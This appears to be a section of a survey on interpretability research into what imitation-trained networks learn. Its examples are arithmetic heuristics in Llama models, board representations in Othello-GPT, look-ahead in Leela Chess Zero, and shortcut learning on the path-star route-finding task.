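GPT-J's mistakes fit the clocks. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. Numbers that differ by 10, such as 85 and 95, are in the same place on the clocks with 2, 5 and 10 steps. However, a bag of heuristics could easily make the same mistakes. In the example with three rules, only the rule about the tens digit separates 158 from 168.

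### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two accounts partly describe the same neurons, although *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents them as opposing views, one based on algorithms and the other on heuristics. For example, a neuron that responds when the answer ends in 5 matches a digit pattern in the heuristic account and reads the ten-step clock in the algorithmic one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found neurons for the last digit and the tens digit of a sum in an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1, and it credits Nikankin and colleagues with finding the same features earlier.

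The way Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition also fits both descriptions. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes how it adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92, another uses only the last digits to find that it ends in 5, and combining the two gives 95. The two pathways could be a range rule and a remainder rule, or a coarse clock and a fine one.

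The main disagreement is about whether a procedure organises the neurons. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that one does, because separate groups of neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds. When they ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231 and replaced the units group's activity with its activity from 261 + 512, the answer changed from 578 to 573. Swapping the units group gave the predicted mix of digits in 51% of additions, compared with 33% for the tens group and 68.5% for the hundreds group. These results don't settle the disagreement, because an unorganised set of rules about separate digits would respond to the swaps in much the same way.

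Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, provide stronger evidence of organisation. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, they found 28 neurons (0.2% of the layer) that account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Switching them off cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%.

The 28 neurons form six clusters, one for each clock. Each neuron in a cluster contributes an arrow on that clock's face, and the arrows add up to one that points to the sum. The cluster for the two-step clock has two neurons, one for odd answers and one for even answers. When the researchers switched off this pair, the model gave more probability to neighbouring numbers that were odd when the correct answer was even, or even when it was odd.

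The model also uses these neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When the researchers inserted the relevant activity from month questions into ordinary additions, the model gave the predicted sum or, oddly, that sum plus 100 in over 60% of cases, and it never gave a month. This mechanism isn't shallow by the earlier measure, because other parts of the network can reuse its result.

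Some of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B may convert a result that earlier layers have already computed into scores for particular tokens. The neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 is in layer 24, but their own probe could read the answer well before that layer. Removing such heuristics would still ruin the answer, so the ablations don't show whether the heuristics calculate the result or read it out. "Bag of heuristics" describes many of the individual neurons well, but it probably understates how organised they are.

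Other models may work differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that several strategies work for networks trained only on addition, with each number as a single token, and that the representations they learn depend partly on chance and on the training method.

### Sums in words and code

A rule that responds to the written form "226 − 68 =" might not help with a word problem about someone who has 226 apples and gives away 68. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this on three Llama models in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* They identified the important neurons separately for symbols, word problems and Python code, then examined the neurons that all three formats shared.

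In Llama-3-8B, these shared neurons were enough to restore nearly all the performance on addition and subtraction when the researchers replaced the activations of the other neurons in the second half of the network with their averages. Performance collapsed quickly when they removed the shared neurons, but removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The rules therefore apply well beyond one way of writing a sum.

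The model still does better in some formats than others, getting 97% of multiplications right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words. Naganna and colleagues took problems the model had solved in code or words but failed in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that most failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit rather than from the use of a different circuit. But the successful run's neurons may already carry the finished answer, in which case the transfer supplies the answer without repairing the calculation.

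Only 31% of the shared neurons had exactly the same heuristic types in all three formats, although the types overlapped substantially. The neurons may follow somewhat different rules in different formats, or the heuristic labels may be imprecise.

### How far the arithmetic results reach

The labels depend on human choices. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types by looking at plots, and they set the 60% threshold by estimating by hand how many neurons it would misclassify. They label a neuron that responds to second numbers from 105 to 205 as "100 to 200", the nearest range on their list. They point out that people look for patterns they can recognise, which may not be the ones the network uses.

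The method a model uses may also depend on how it splits numbers into tokens. Llama 3 reads a number such as 226 as one token, so it has no separate digits to work on. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read one digit at a time may use other methods, and Baeumel and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for each digit position in one such model, Gemma 2 9B.

Sums of several numbers show more clearly where a small rule stops working. A model that writes an answer from left to right has to anticipate carries from digits it hasn't reached. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), models do this by checking only the next digit position, whatever kind of tokens they use. With two numbers, that is enough unless the digits in that position add up to 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits. With four numbers, that position can itself receive a carry of up to 3,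 so any total ending in 7, 8 or 9 leaves the carry uncertain, which also happens three times in ten with random digits. The paper reports that all the models it tested have trouble adding several numbers because of this rule.

In all of these experiments, the models answered without writing out their working, and most of the experiments used models released between 2021 and 2024. When a model writes out the steps of a long sum, it needs its internal rules only for each small step, and the written steps can follow an ordinary algorithm.

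The results show that a network can be highly competent at a task when each of its important neurons responds only to a narrow pattern. They also show that removing one kind of cue may leave most of the behaviour intact, so an imitator that passes such a test need not have a goal model. The clusters in layer 18 are a reason to be equally careful about ruling out a goal model, because neurons that look like separate rules can jointly carry out a general procedure. A goal model might look like a collection of rules to somebody who examined it one neuron at a time.

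Arithmetic can't show whether imitators track goals, because it has no demonstrator's goal to infer. Nearly everyone who writes a sum like "226 − 68 =" presumably wants the right answer, which depends only on the numbers. The problems are also regular, and there are only about 45,000 subtractions with numbers up to 300 and no negative answers, so a modest number of rules can cover them. By contrast, a walker who finds the usual street closed may be in a situation that none of the learned rules fits.

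## What have networks trained on board games learned?

A board game has too many positions for a network to learn a separate rule for each. A program can work out the right answer in any position, so researchers can check what a network's activity represents. They have looked most closely at two networks. One was trained to predict moves in Othello games that a program played at random, so it had no purposeful play to copy. The other is part of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero and imitates a search program that plays to win.

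### A board the network never received

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves to find out whether it would memorise surface statistics or represent the process that produced the moves. The lists contain only the squares played, without the rules, the colours or the flips. The network, known as Othello-GPT, has eight layers and 25 million parameters. Most later studies use the version trained on 20 million games in which every move was chosen at random from the legal ones, so the best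 it can do is give each legal move the same probability.

The network learned the task well. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) found that its most probable move was legal in 99.94% of about 59,000 positions. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the probability it gives to illegal moves is low for most of the game but rises to 7.1% by the 58th move.

Probes can read the board from the network's activity. Li and colleagues first used them to classify squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but probes with an extra layer misclassified as few as 1.7% of squares. Singh, Wen and colleagues recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) that Neel Nanda and others then found that linear probes also work if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move. Those probes are right more than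 99% of the time from layer 4 onwards, with layers numbered 0 to 7.

Some of that accuracy is possible without tracking flips, because many discs still have the colour they started with. To measure how much, Garg trained a predictor on where each disc was placed, when, and by whom, with no information about flips. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with 99% for the linear probe, so the network must be working out flips.

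The network's output also depends on this internal board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which researchers edited the network's activity until the probe read a different position. The network then predicted moves that were legal in the new position. Other networks seem to learn such a board too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and found that they had learned very similar board features.

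### A rule for four squares

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues found that the network works out the state of the board using many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. A programmer would instead write one procedure that finds the flipped discs after any move.

The most closely studied example is a neuron in layer 1. It responds when a player has just played A4 and the next two squares in the line, B4 and C4, are occupied. It shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This shift is reasonable because a disc on A4 often traps the discs beside it, which then belong to the player who just moved. A neuron in layer 0 suppresses the response if B4 is empty.

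The rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it does not depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4. If A4 was a legal move only because of a diagonal, those discs may not have flipped, and the neuron then pushes their squares towards the wrong owner. Later layers correct the mistake, so the network takes longer to reach the right board. In the probes, the apparent owner of other squares also often changes back and forth before settling around layer 5.

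Other neurons compute the legal moves from the board. Each square has 15 to 18 patterns that make a move there legal, for a total of 1,036. Each pattern is a line of the opponent's discs that ends in one of the player's own. Lin and colleagues scored each neuron as a detector of these patterns using F1, which combines how often its responses are correct with how many of the relevant cases it detects. A perfect detector scores 1. In layers 4 to 6 alone, neurons with a score above 0.99 covered 75.2% of the patterns, and neurons with a score above 0.9 covered 90.6%. A typical neuron of this kind responds to several patterns that all make the same move legal.

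Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and hardly affected other moves. The drop is small, but each move has a probability of only about 10% when ten are legal, and other neurons may support the same move. In layer 7, switching off a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by an average of 15 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that these neurons lower the probabilities of moves because training rewards equal probabilities for legal moves.

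Some neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is a useful cue because playing in a corner can't be legal in the first few moves but often is near the end. Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the whole network is a bag of independent heuristics, although they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

### Was a neater algorithm available?

The obvious way to work out an Othello board is to update it after every move, which can take 60 sequential steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It also can't reuse the finished board from move 20 to work out the board at move 21, because the finished board exists only in the later layers and the computation for move 21 needs it in the earlier ones.

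A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post made this argument and concluded that the network has to work with half-finished boards that are probably, but not certainly, right. The commenter could not think of a clearly better design for a network of this shape. Another commenter, who had also looked for one, agreed that a bag of heuristics might be close to the best solution. If so, the heuristics reflect the limits of the architecture as well as the kinds of solution that training favours.

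Another comment questioned whether separate rules and an algorithm are alternatives. A circuit can add two numbers in a fixed number of steps using parts that each perform only a simple local check, yet a short recipe generates the whole circuit. If a short recipe could also generate Othello-GPT's rules, the rules together would amount to an algorithm running in parallel. The A4 rule counts somewhat against this, because such a recipe would presumably have included a check on whose discs were there.

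Later work complicates these findings. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found neurons that seemed to detect particular flips, such as one for a line of discs ending at C2. Maar matched neurons to rules defined by the disc at the end of the line, the direction, and the number of discs to flip. For each move, Maar set every neuron in a layer to its average activity except those matching the rules that applied to that move. If the matched neurons do the flipping, the right discs should still flip. The results were no better than with every neuron set to its average, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched that far fewer were set to their average.

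Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out readable rules. The experiment tested only one family of rules, and Maar warns that the code may have contained a bug. Maar also found that attention heads copy each disc's owner from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. This looks more like a general mechanism than a rule for one pattern, though Maar says this description only roughly approximates what the heads do.

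Singh and colleagues tested the neurons more systematically by trying to predict each one's activity with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. Trees up to four questions deep gave good predictions for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. When they replaced such neurons with the trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately.

Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. On the 48 squares away from the centre, this reduced the probability of the matching move to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions. When a different pattern made the same move legal, the probability fell that far in only 0.8% of positions. The neurons therefore affect the moves that their trees predict, but the network can usually produce those moves without them. They think that the remaining neurons probably take part in more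 distributed computations.

"Bag of heuristics" is thus a fair description of about half of layer 5, but it is less certain that it describes how the network works out the board. Even where the description fits, the network can still have a model of the game. The rules build a single representation of the board, which later rules use regardless of the moves that led to it. Because other parts of the network can reuse this representation, it isn't shallow, even if the individual rules may be.

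### When the players want to win

Li and colleagues also trained a version of Othello-GPT on about 140,000 real games, in which the players were trying to win. Yuan and Søgaard used both the real and the random games. The models they trained from scratch on all the real games chose illegal moves 4 to 6% of the time. Models trained on 200,000 random games did so 14 to 21% of the time, but the rate fell below 0.1% with the full set of millions of random games. Good players choose from a narrower range of moves, which probably makes a legal move easier to guess from limited data.

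A network can use this narrower range without representing why the players keep to it. The version trained on championship games seems to depend on familiar sequences. Cao and colleagues report that replacing a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones makes it produce mostly invalid games. The version trained on random games copes much better. In this case, purposeful demonstrations led to a worse, or at least less dependable, model of the board.

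### Copying a program that deliberates

Leela's demonstrator also plays to win, and it gets its moves by calculation. The neural network guides the engine's search by suggesting moves (the policy) and estimating who will win (the value). Moves that look promising get more visits, and the engine plays the one with the most. Training then adjusts the policy to lower the penalty

L = −Σ_a (N(a)/N) log π_θ(a | s),

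where N(a) is the number of visits to move *a* and N is the total. If 600 of 800 visits went to a knight move, the policy should give that move a probability of 0.75. This is the penalty for behaviour cloning, with a spread of actions in place of a single one.

The policy network thus learns to imitate the final tally of a search, from training data that leave out the lines of play the search examined. It has to produce a similar tally in one pass through 15 layers. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied was trained on searches by an earlier model. It has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without doing any search.

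### Does Leela's network look ahead?

Most chess positions don't require calculation, so Jenner and colleagues looked for ones that probably do. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have a single winning move and a known best continuation. They removed the puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve and those that the main network got wrong, which left about 22,500.

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues call these the first, second and third moves. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its choice should depend on information about h4, where nothing happens until the third move.

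They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly, for example by adding or removing one piece. They chose changes that altered the main network's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's, because such changes should have little effect on a shallow heuristic. They then inserted activity from the altered position into the run on the original position, one square at a time, and measured the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability.

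In layer 10, patching the square of the third move lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

A single attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Removing only the head's connection between those two squares, one of about 1.5 million connections in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

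Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a rook or a knight. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and stopped them from carrying information away from its new square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to work out what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

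Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the square of the third move, given the square of the first, and it was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe's accuracy came at least partly from what the network had learned.

Together these results are good evidence of look-ahead, but they come from an unusual set of positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play, and did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search would.

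### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz traced the look-ahead as far as the seventh move and found that probes were less accurate for moves further ahead. To test whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz picked 609 puzzles in which the network was split about evenly between two good first moves. Patching the square of the *third* move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This is what should happen if the network chooses between the moves partly based on where they lead.

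The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player followed up on another square, especially if the follow-up led to checkmate. In puzzles where all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had much effect.

Cruz admits that the results can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The network may have learned a template for "sacrifice, capture, follow-up" rather than a general way of exploring moves. If so, the template is somewhat flexible, because the same head appears to respond whether the pattern begins at the first move or the third. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) break the network's computation down further, into pathways for particular tactical considerations, and report that the network follows these in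 parallel.

The post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* argues that look-ahead can't account for a substantial part of Leela's success with puzzles. In a reply, one of the researchers behind the look-ahead study thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, but disagreed that anyone had ruled out a larger part. The researcher seems right to concede that the part may be small, because puzzles chosen for their difficulty can't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play.

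### Right answers that the network discards

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela's network got wrong. Sandmann and colleagues examined these failures with a method called the logit lens, which shows the move the network would choose if the remaining layers contributed nothing. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed from a queen move to a greedy capture. By layer 9 it was a check, and at layer 12 it was a quiet rook move. The winning knight sacrifice appeared only in the final output.

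In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, the winning move appeared partway through the network and then disappeared. Using much the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network, once the first winning move had been played for it, gave each later move in the winning line a probability above 50%.

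On the forgotten puzzles, look-ahead still ran and still supported the winning move, but the network chose a different move. The researchers repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles to check whether look-ahead had failed, which would be the simplest explanation. The square of the third move again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Removing the single connection in layer 12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

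The network usually chose a safer move. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. It did this even though its own value estimate was better for the position after the correct move in 97% of cases. In 63.4%, the correct move still ranked first just before the last block of neurons, so the change often happened in that block.

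Sandmann and colleagues calculated how much the moves favoured at each layer would change king safety and threats, using measures from another chess engine, Stockfish. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

The researchers then tested whether this preference causes the mistakes. They used ordinary positions to find the direction of change in the network's activity that makes it give more weight to the opponent's threats, then shifted layer 13's activity the opposite way. The network then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Shifting the activity in random directions helped much less.

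This is strong evidence that the preference for safety matters, but some of the 71.7% may not be answers that the push uncovered. With the same push, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. The push makes the network play more aggressively, which usually helps in puzzles. It also made the network fail some puzzles it had previously solved.

The preference for safety is useful in most games. In a tournament between policies read from different layers, the policy from the second-to-last layer was rated about 1670, compared with 2268 for the full network. The last layer therefore makes the network much stronger overall, although it overrides some of the network's best moves.

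When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the network wasn't copying a cautious demonstrator. If these positions had been in the training data, the penalty would have pushed the network towards the solution. They probably weren't, and the network relied on a preference that works in more familiar positions. Some imitation-trained robots fail in a similar way when a habit overrides information about where the target is.

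Finding look-ahead inside an imitator is not enough to predict what it will do, because look-ahead and heuristics both contribute to the score of each move, and the outcome depends on their relative strength in that position. Likewise, a mistake that looks like the result of a shallow rule doesn't show that the network failed to calculate the answer. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, but they traced the cause in only one and do not know exactly how that network implements the preference for safety.

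### Following a purpose that never changes

Neither the Othello studies nor the chess studies show a network inferring what its demonstrator wants. Othello-GPT was trained on random games, which have no aim, and Leela's search always aims to win. Training can build that aim into how the network evaluates every move, without a separate variable for the goal. Leela's look-ahead could then work exactly as Jenner and colleagues describe and still be useless for predicting a player who was trying to lose.

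Two other studies involve demonstrators that differ from one another but have the same goal. Maia is a chess network that imitates human players at a chosen skill level, without search. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that the layers that matter most for knight forks are deeper at higher skill settings. The network therefore uses different parts of its computation to predict stronger and weaker players, but the user supplies the skill level and both kinds of player are trying to win.

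In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small networks on a mixture of Othello-like games with different rules. The networks learned a shared representation of the board, so probes trained on one game could edit the board representation in another almost as well as that game's own probes. When the rules conflicted, the networks resolved which ones applied in a specific part of the computation, which the researchers could steer. This is closer to goal-based prediction, because the network needs a hidden fact about the game to predict the next move. But that fact is which rules apply, not what a player is trying to achieve. To predict moves in games where some players tried to win and others tried to lose, a network would have to infer each player's goal from the moves.

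## When does training on demonstrations teach shortcuts instead of planning?

In path-finding tasks, unlike in chess, researchers can set a different goal in every example and include it in the network's input. The network then doesn't need to infer anything about the demonstrator, only to use the goal to choose its steps. Even so, networks trained on correct routes often ignore the goal.

### A map with one real choice

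*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced the path-star task, in which several paths of equal length lead away from a central node and never meet, and one of them ends at the goal. The network receives a list of the connections in random order, along with the central node and the goal, and has to write out the route between them.

Suppose the centre is node 40 and there are two paths, 40 → 8 → 21 → 63 and 40 → 57 → 12 → 95. The network sees this list, in which the node nearer the centre always comes first in its pair:

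12–95, 40–8, 21–63, 57–12, 40–57, 8–21.

If the goal is 95, the correct route is 40, 57, 12, 95. The numbers are random and change from one example to the next, so the network can't learn that 57 is usually a good move.

The easiest way to solve the puzzle is to work backwards from the goal, 95. The only pair that ends in 95 starts with 12, the only pair that ends in 12 starts with 57, and 57 is next to the centre, 40. Someone who worked forwards would have to follow each path until one reached 95. Either way, the route contains only one choice. It can go from 40 to either 8 or 57, and the correct one depends on the goal. After 57 there is only one way to go, whatever the goal is.

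### How copying hides the goal

Networks usually learn such routes by teacher forcing, which is also how language models learn from text. At each step the network sees the correct route so far, even if it would have gone wrong earlier, and predicts the next node. The penalty for the example above is

L = −log P(57 | m) − log P(12 | m, 57) − log P(95 | m, 57, 12),

where m is the list together with the start and the goal. This is behaviour cloning, with the correct steps so far as part of the situation.

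The last two terms have an easy solution. To predict what follows 57, the network can find the pair that starts with 57 and copy the other number, without using the goal or the rest of the map. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was responding to his trainer's involuntary cues. The network's cue is the part of the route it is shown during training.

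The cheat also removes most of the training signal that could have helped the network learn the first step. Starting from the goal, the network could find 12 with one lookup and 57 with one more, so the later steps could have taught it to work backwards a little at a time. Once it predicts those steps by copying, their penalties are close to zero and no longer push it towards another method. Only the penalty on the first step is left, and reducing it requires learning the whole backward search at once.

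Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 examples: a small transformer, the language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. On graphs with five paths, all three fitted the training examples perfectly, which means they had memorised the first steps. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the route in 19.1%, 19.4% and 20.2% of cases, about the rate expected from picking a path at random. With *d* paths, accuracy was generally close to 1/*d*. The researchers trained the networks that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data, in case a general method appeared late, as it does in grokking, but none did.

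Researchers tested for the cheat by giving the trained networks a randomly chosen first node. With five paths, the networks followed that node's path to its end at least 99.5% of the time, wherever it led.

These networks go wrong at the first step and carry out the rest almost perfectly, whereas the common worry about imitators is that small mistakes accumulate over a long task. Averaging accuracy over steps would hide the problem. With five paths of four nodes each, a network that guesses the first node and copies the other three gets 80% of its steps right under teacher forcing but finds only 20% of the routes.

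### Why is the first step so hard?

The first step is hard to learn on its own, even when the cheat can't draw the network towards a bad solution. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, so that there was nothing to copy, it got only 18.9% right with five paths.

They explain this as a search through possible programs. Suppose the network can learn lookups of the form "find this number in the list and read the number *k* places before it", with ten possible values of *k*. If the solution chains four lookups, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 possible chains. A chain with one wrong lookup ends at an arbitrary node, so its first step is no better than a guess. Getting three of the four lookups right therefore doesn't lower the penalty, and training has no partial success to build on. In general, with |C| possible operations and *l* steps, there are |C|^*l* chains,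 a number that grows exponentially with path length.

This argument is informal, and Bachmann and Nagarajan list exceptions to it. If the network tends to use the same lookup at every stage, it has only ten possibilities to try. Short paths are also manageable, and earlier training may have taught the network to search. The argument also assumes that training chooses between separate programs, while real training adjusts many weights gradually. The argument is a good reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't prove that the task is impossible to learn.

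Two other experiments changed what the network could copy. In one, it had to write the route in reverse, starting from the goal. In the other, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call teacherless training, blank tokens replaced the correct earlier steps, so the network had to predict the whole route from the map alone. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, as percentages:

| Graph | Ordinary training | Following a path from a given first node | First node only | Route in reverse | Teacherless |
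|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 4 nodes | 48.9 | 99.8 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 paths of 4 nodes | 19.4 | 100 | 18.9 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 paths of 4 nodes | 10.3 | 99.8 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 paths of 4 nodes | 3.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 2 paths of 19 nodes | 49.2 | 99.7 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

When the route is reversed, each step is again a single lookup, so a rule as shallow as the cheat solves the task. The teacherless results are more impressive because the network had to work out the route before writing its first node. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which is what we would expect if it was working backwards. But teacherless training failed on the larger graphs, and the two smaller networks almost never learned from it.

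A method for working backwards from any goal is far more compact than 200,000 memorised first steps, so by the compression argument, the networks should have learned the method. They memorised the first steps instead, because training doesn't always find a compact solution when one exists.

### Is the cheat to blame?

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with fiction. A novelist may settle a plot twist before writing the scenes that prepare for it. A network given those scenes in training can use them to predict the twist, so it may never learn to set one up. They did not test this, and later work gives some reason to doubt that the problem is so general.

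In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the failure and wrote a program showing that an ordinary left-to-right transformer can represent a solution, so the networks fail to learn something they could in principle do. A small transformer did learn the task when the goal came before the list of connections and the list kept each path's connections together and in order. But in such a list the right first node is always the same number of places before the goal, so the network could have found it by counting, which would be another shortcut.

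In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) found several ways to teach left-to-right transformers the task even when the list was in random order. Two were hiding some of the correct earlier steps during training and choosing the goal from anywhere along the route instead of always using the end. Mixing paths of different lengths also helped, as did training on branching trees and testing on path-stars.

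Some of these changes work even though they leave the cheat available, so preventing it can't be essential. Frydenlund argues that they all work by breaking the task into easier versions of itself. If the goal is sometimes right next to the centre, the network only has to copy it. A goal one node further out requires one lookup, and the network can build up from there to more distant goals.

The improvements were limited to small graphs and became less reliable with more or longer paths. Choosing the goal from anywhere along the route worked in only 3 of 20 runs with a fixed set of examples and conditions close to the original ones.

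In another of Frydenlund's experiments, networks had to list each path's first node together with its last, which involves no choice between paths. They learned which nodes were first and which were last, but mostly failed to pair them up. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing a path from scattered connections, not planning. The two seem hardly different in this task, where planning consists of finding out where each first step leads.

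In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed the shortcut by using a binary tree, where the route forks at every node before the goal, so the previous node never determines the next one. With ordinary training, accuracy on the tree rose with more data and larger networks, whereas accuracy on a two-path star stayed at 50% however many examples the network saw.

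Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the absence of the cheat. But the tree also provides the easier steps that Frydenlund's explanation requires. At the last fork, one of the two options is the goal, and at the fork before it, the goal is one connection further away. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be right.

### Training on more than the next step

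In multi-token prediction, the network learns to predict several future tokens from the same point. Huang and colleagues found that predicting just two was enough to solve the two-path star with 100% accuracy after 500,000 examples. At the centre, the network has to predict the second node without having seen the first, so it can't copy. The second node is also closer to the goal, which makes it easier to find by working backwards.

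On a graph with one node between the centre and the goal, a simplified two-layer network provably learns to work backward from the goal when training includes an extra prediction. The first layer learns to attend to the goal, and the second finds the node before it. Ordinary training mixes the signals for the two layers, while the extra prediction gives the first layer its own signal. An eight-layer transformer showed similar backward patterns on a five-path graph.

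Multi-token prediction also helped on problems unrelated to maps. In one, the network had to make a logical formula true by assigning true or false to each variable. Accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% when the network predicted seven tokens at a time. In Countdown, where the network combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Using only 200,000 examples, it solved close to 100% of path-stars in all three shapes they tried, the largest with seven paths. The other training methods they tested, including multi-token prediction, did not do this consistently. Models that can fill in the route's tokens out of order can also solve the task. *On the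 Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy for such models on five paths, although some runs never did better than guessing.

The result can also depend on where the network gets its map. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), a network memorised the individual connections of one huge path-star while learning the routes to some of its end nodes. It could then find routes to the other end nodes, though it had seen those routes only as separate connections.

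The network had arranged its internal representations so that nodes closer together on the map had closer representations. It could therefore choose the first step by comparing these representations, without tracing the route. This resembles the rule "take the street that points most directly at the church tower", which uses the goal but needs little look-ahead. So solving a path-star doesn't always show that a network has searched for the route.

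### When does it pay to use the goal?

Ignoring the goal raises the penalty only at steps where what comes next depends on the goal. If a fraction *q* of all steps are like this, each with *d* equally likely options, ignoring the goal adds *q* log *d* to the average penalty. With five paths of four nodes each, the increase is ¼ × 1.61, or about 0.40. With two paths of 19 nodes each, it is about 0.04. In a binary tree, where every step is a choice between two options, it is 0.69. In recordings of a robot that always reaches for an object in the same place, the increase would be zero.

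However, a large penalty for ignoring the goal is not enough to teach a network to use it. GPT-2 Large did no better than chance when it had to predict only the first node, even though the correct prediction always depended on the goal. The training data must also include some steps where the goal is easy to use, so that the network can learn the harder steps from them.

Easier cues work against planning even when the goal decides every answer. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) tested networks that were given a map and had to pick the correct one of two candidate nodes. One cue was the number of connections that pointed at each candidate. Redirecting one or two connections that weren't on the correct path left the right answer unchanged, but it strongly affected the accuracy of networks that answered directly. It made very little difference to networks that wrote out their reasoning.

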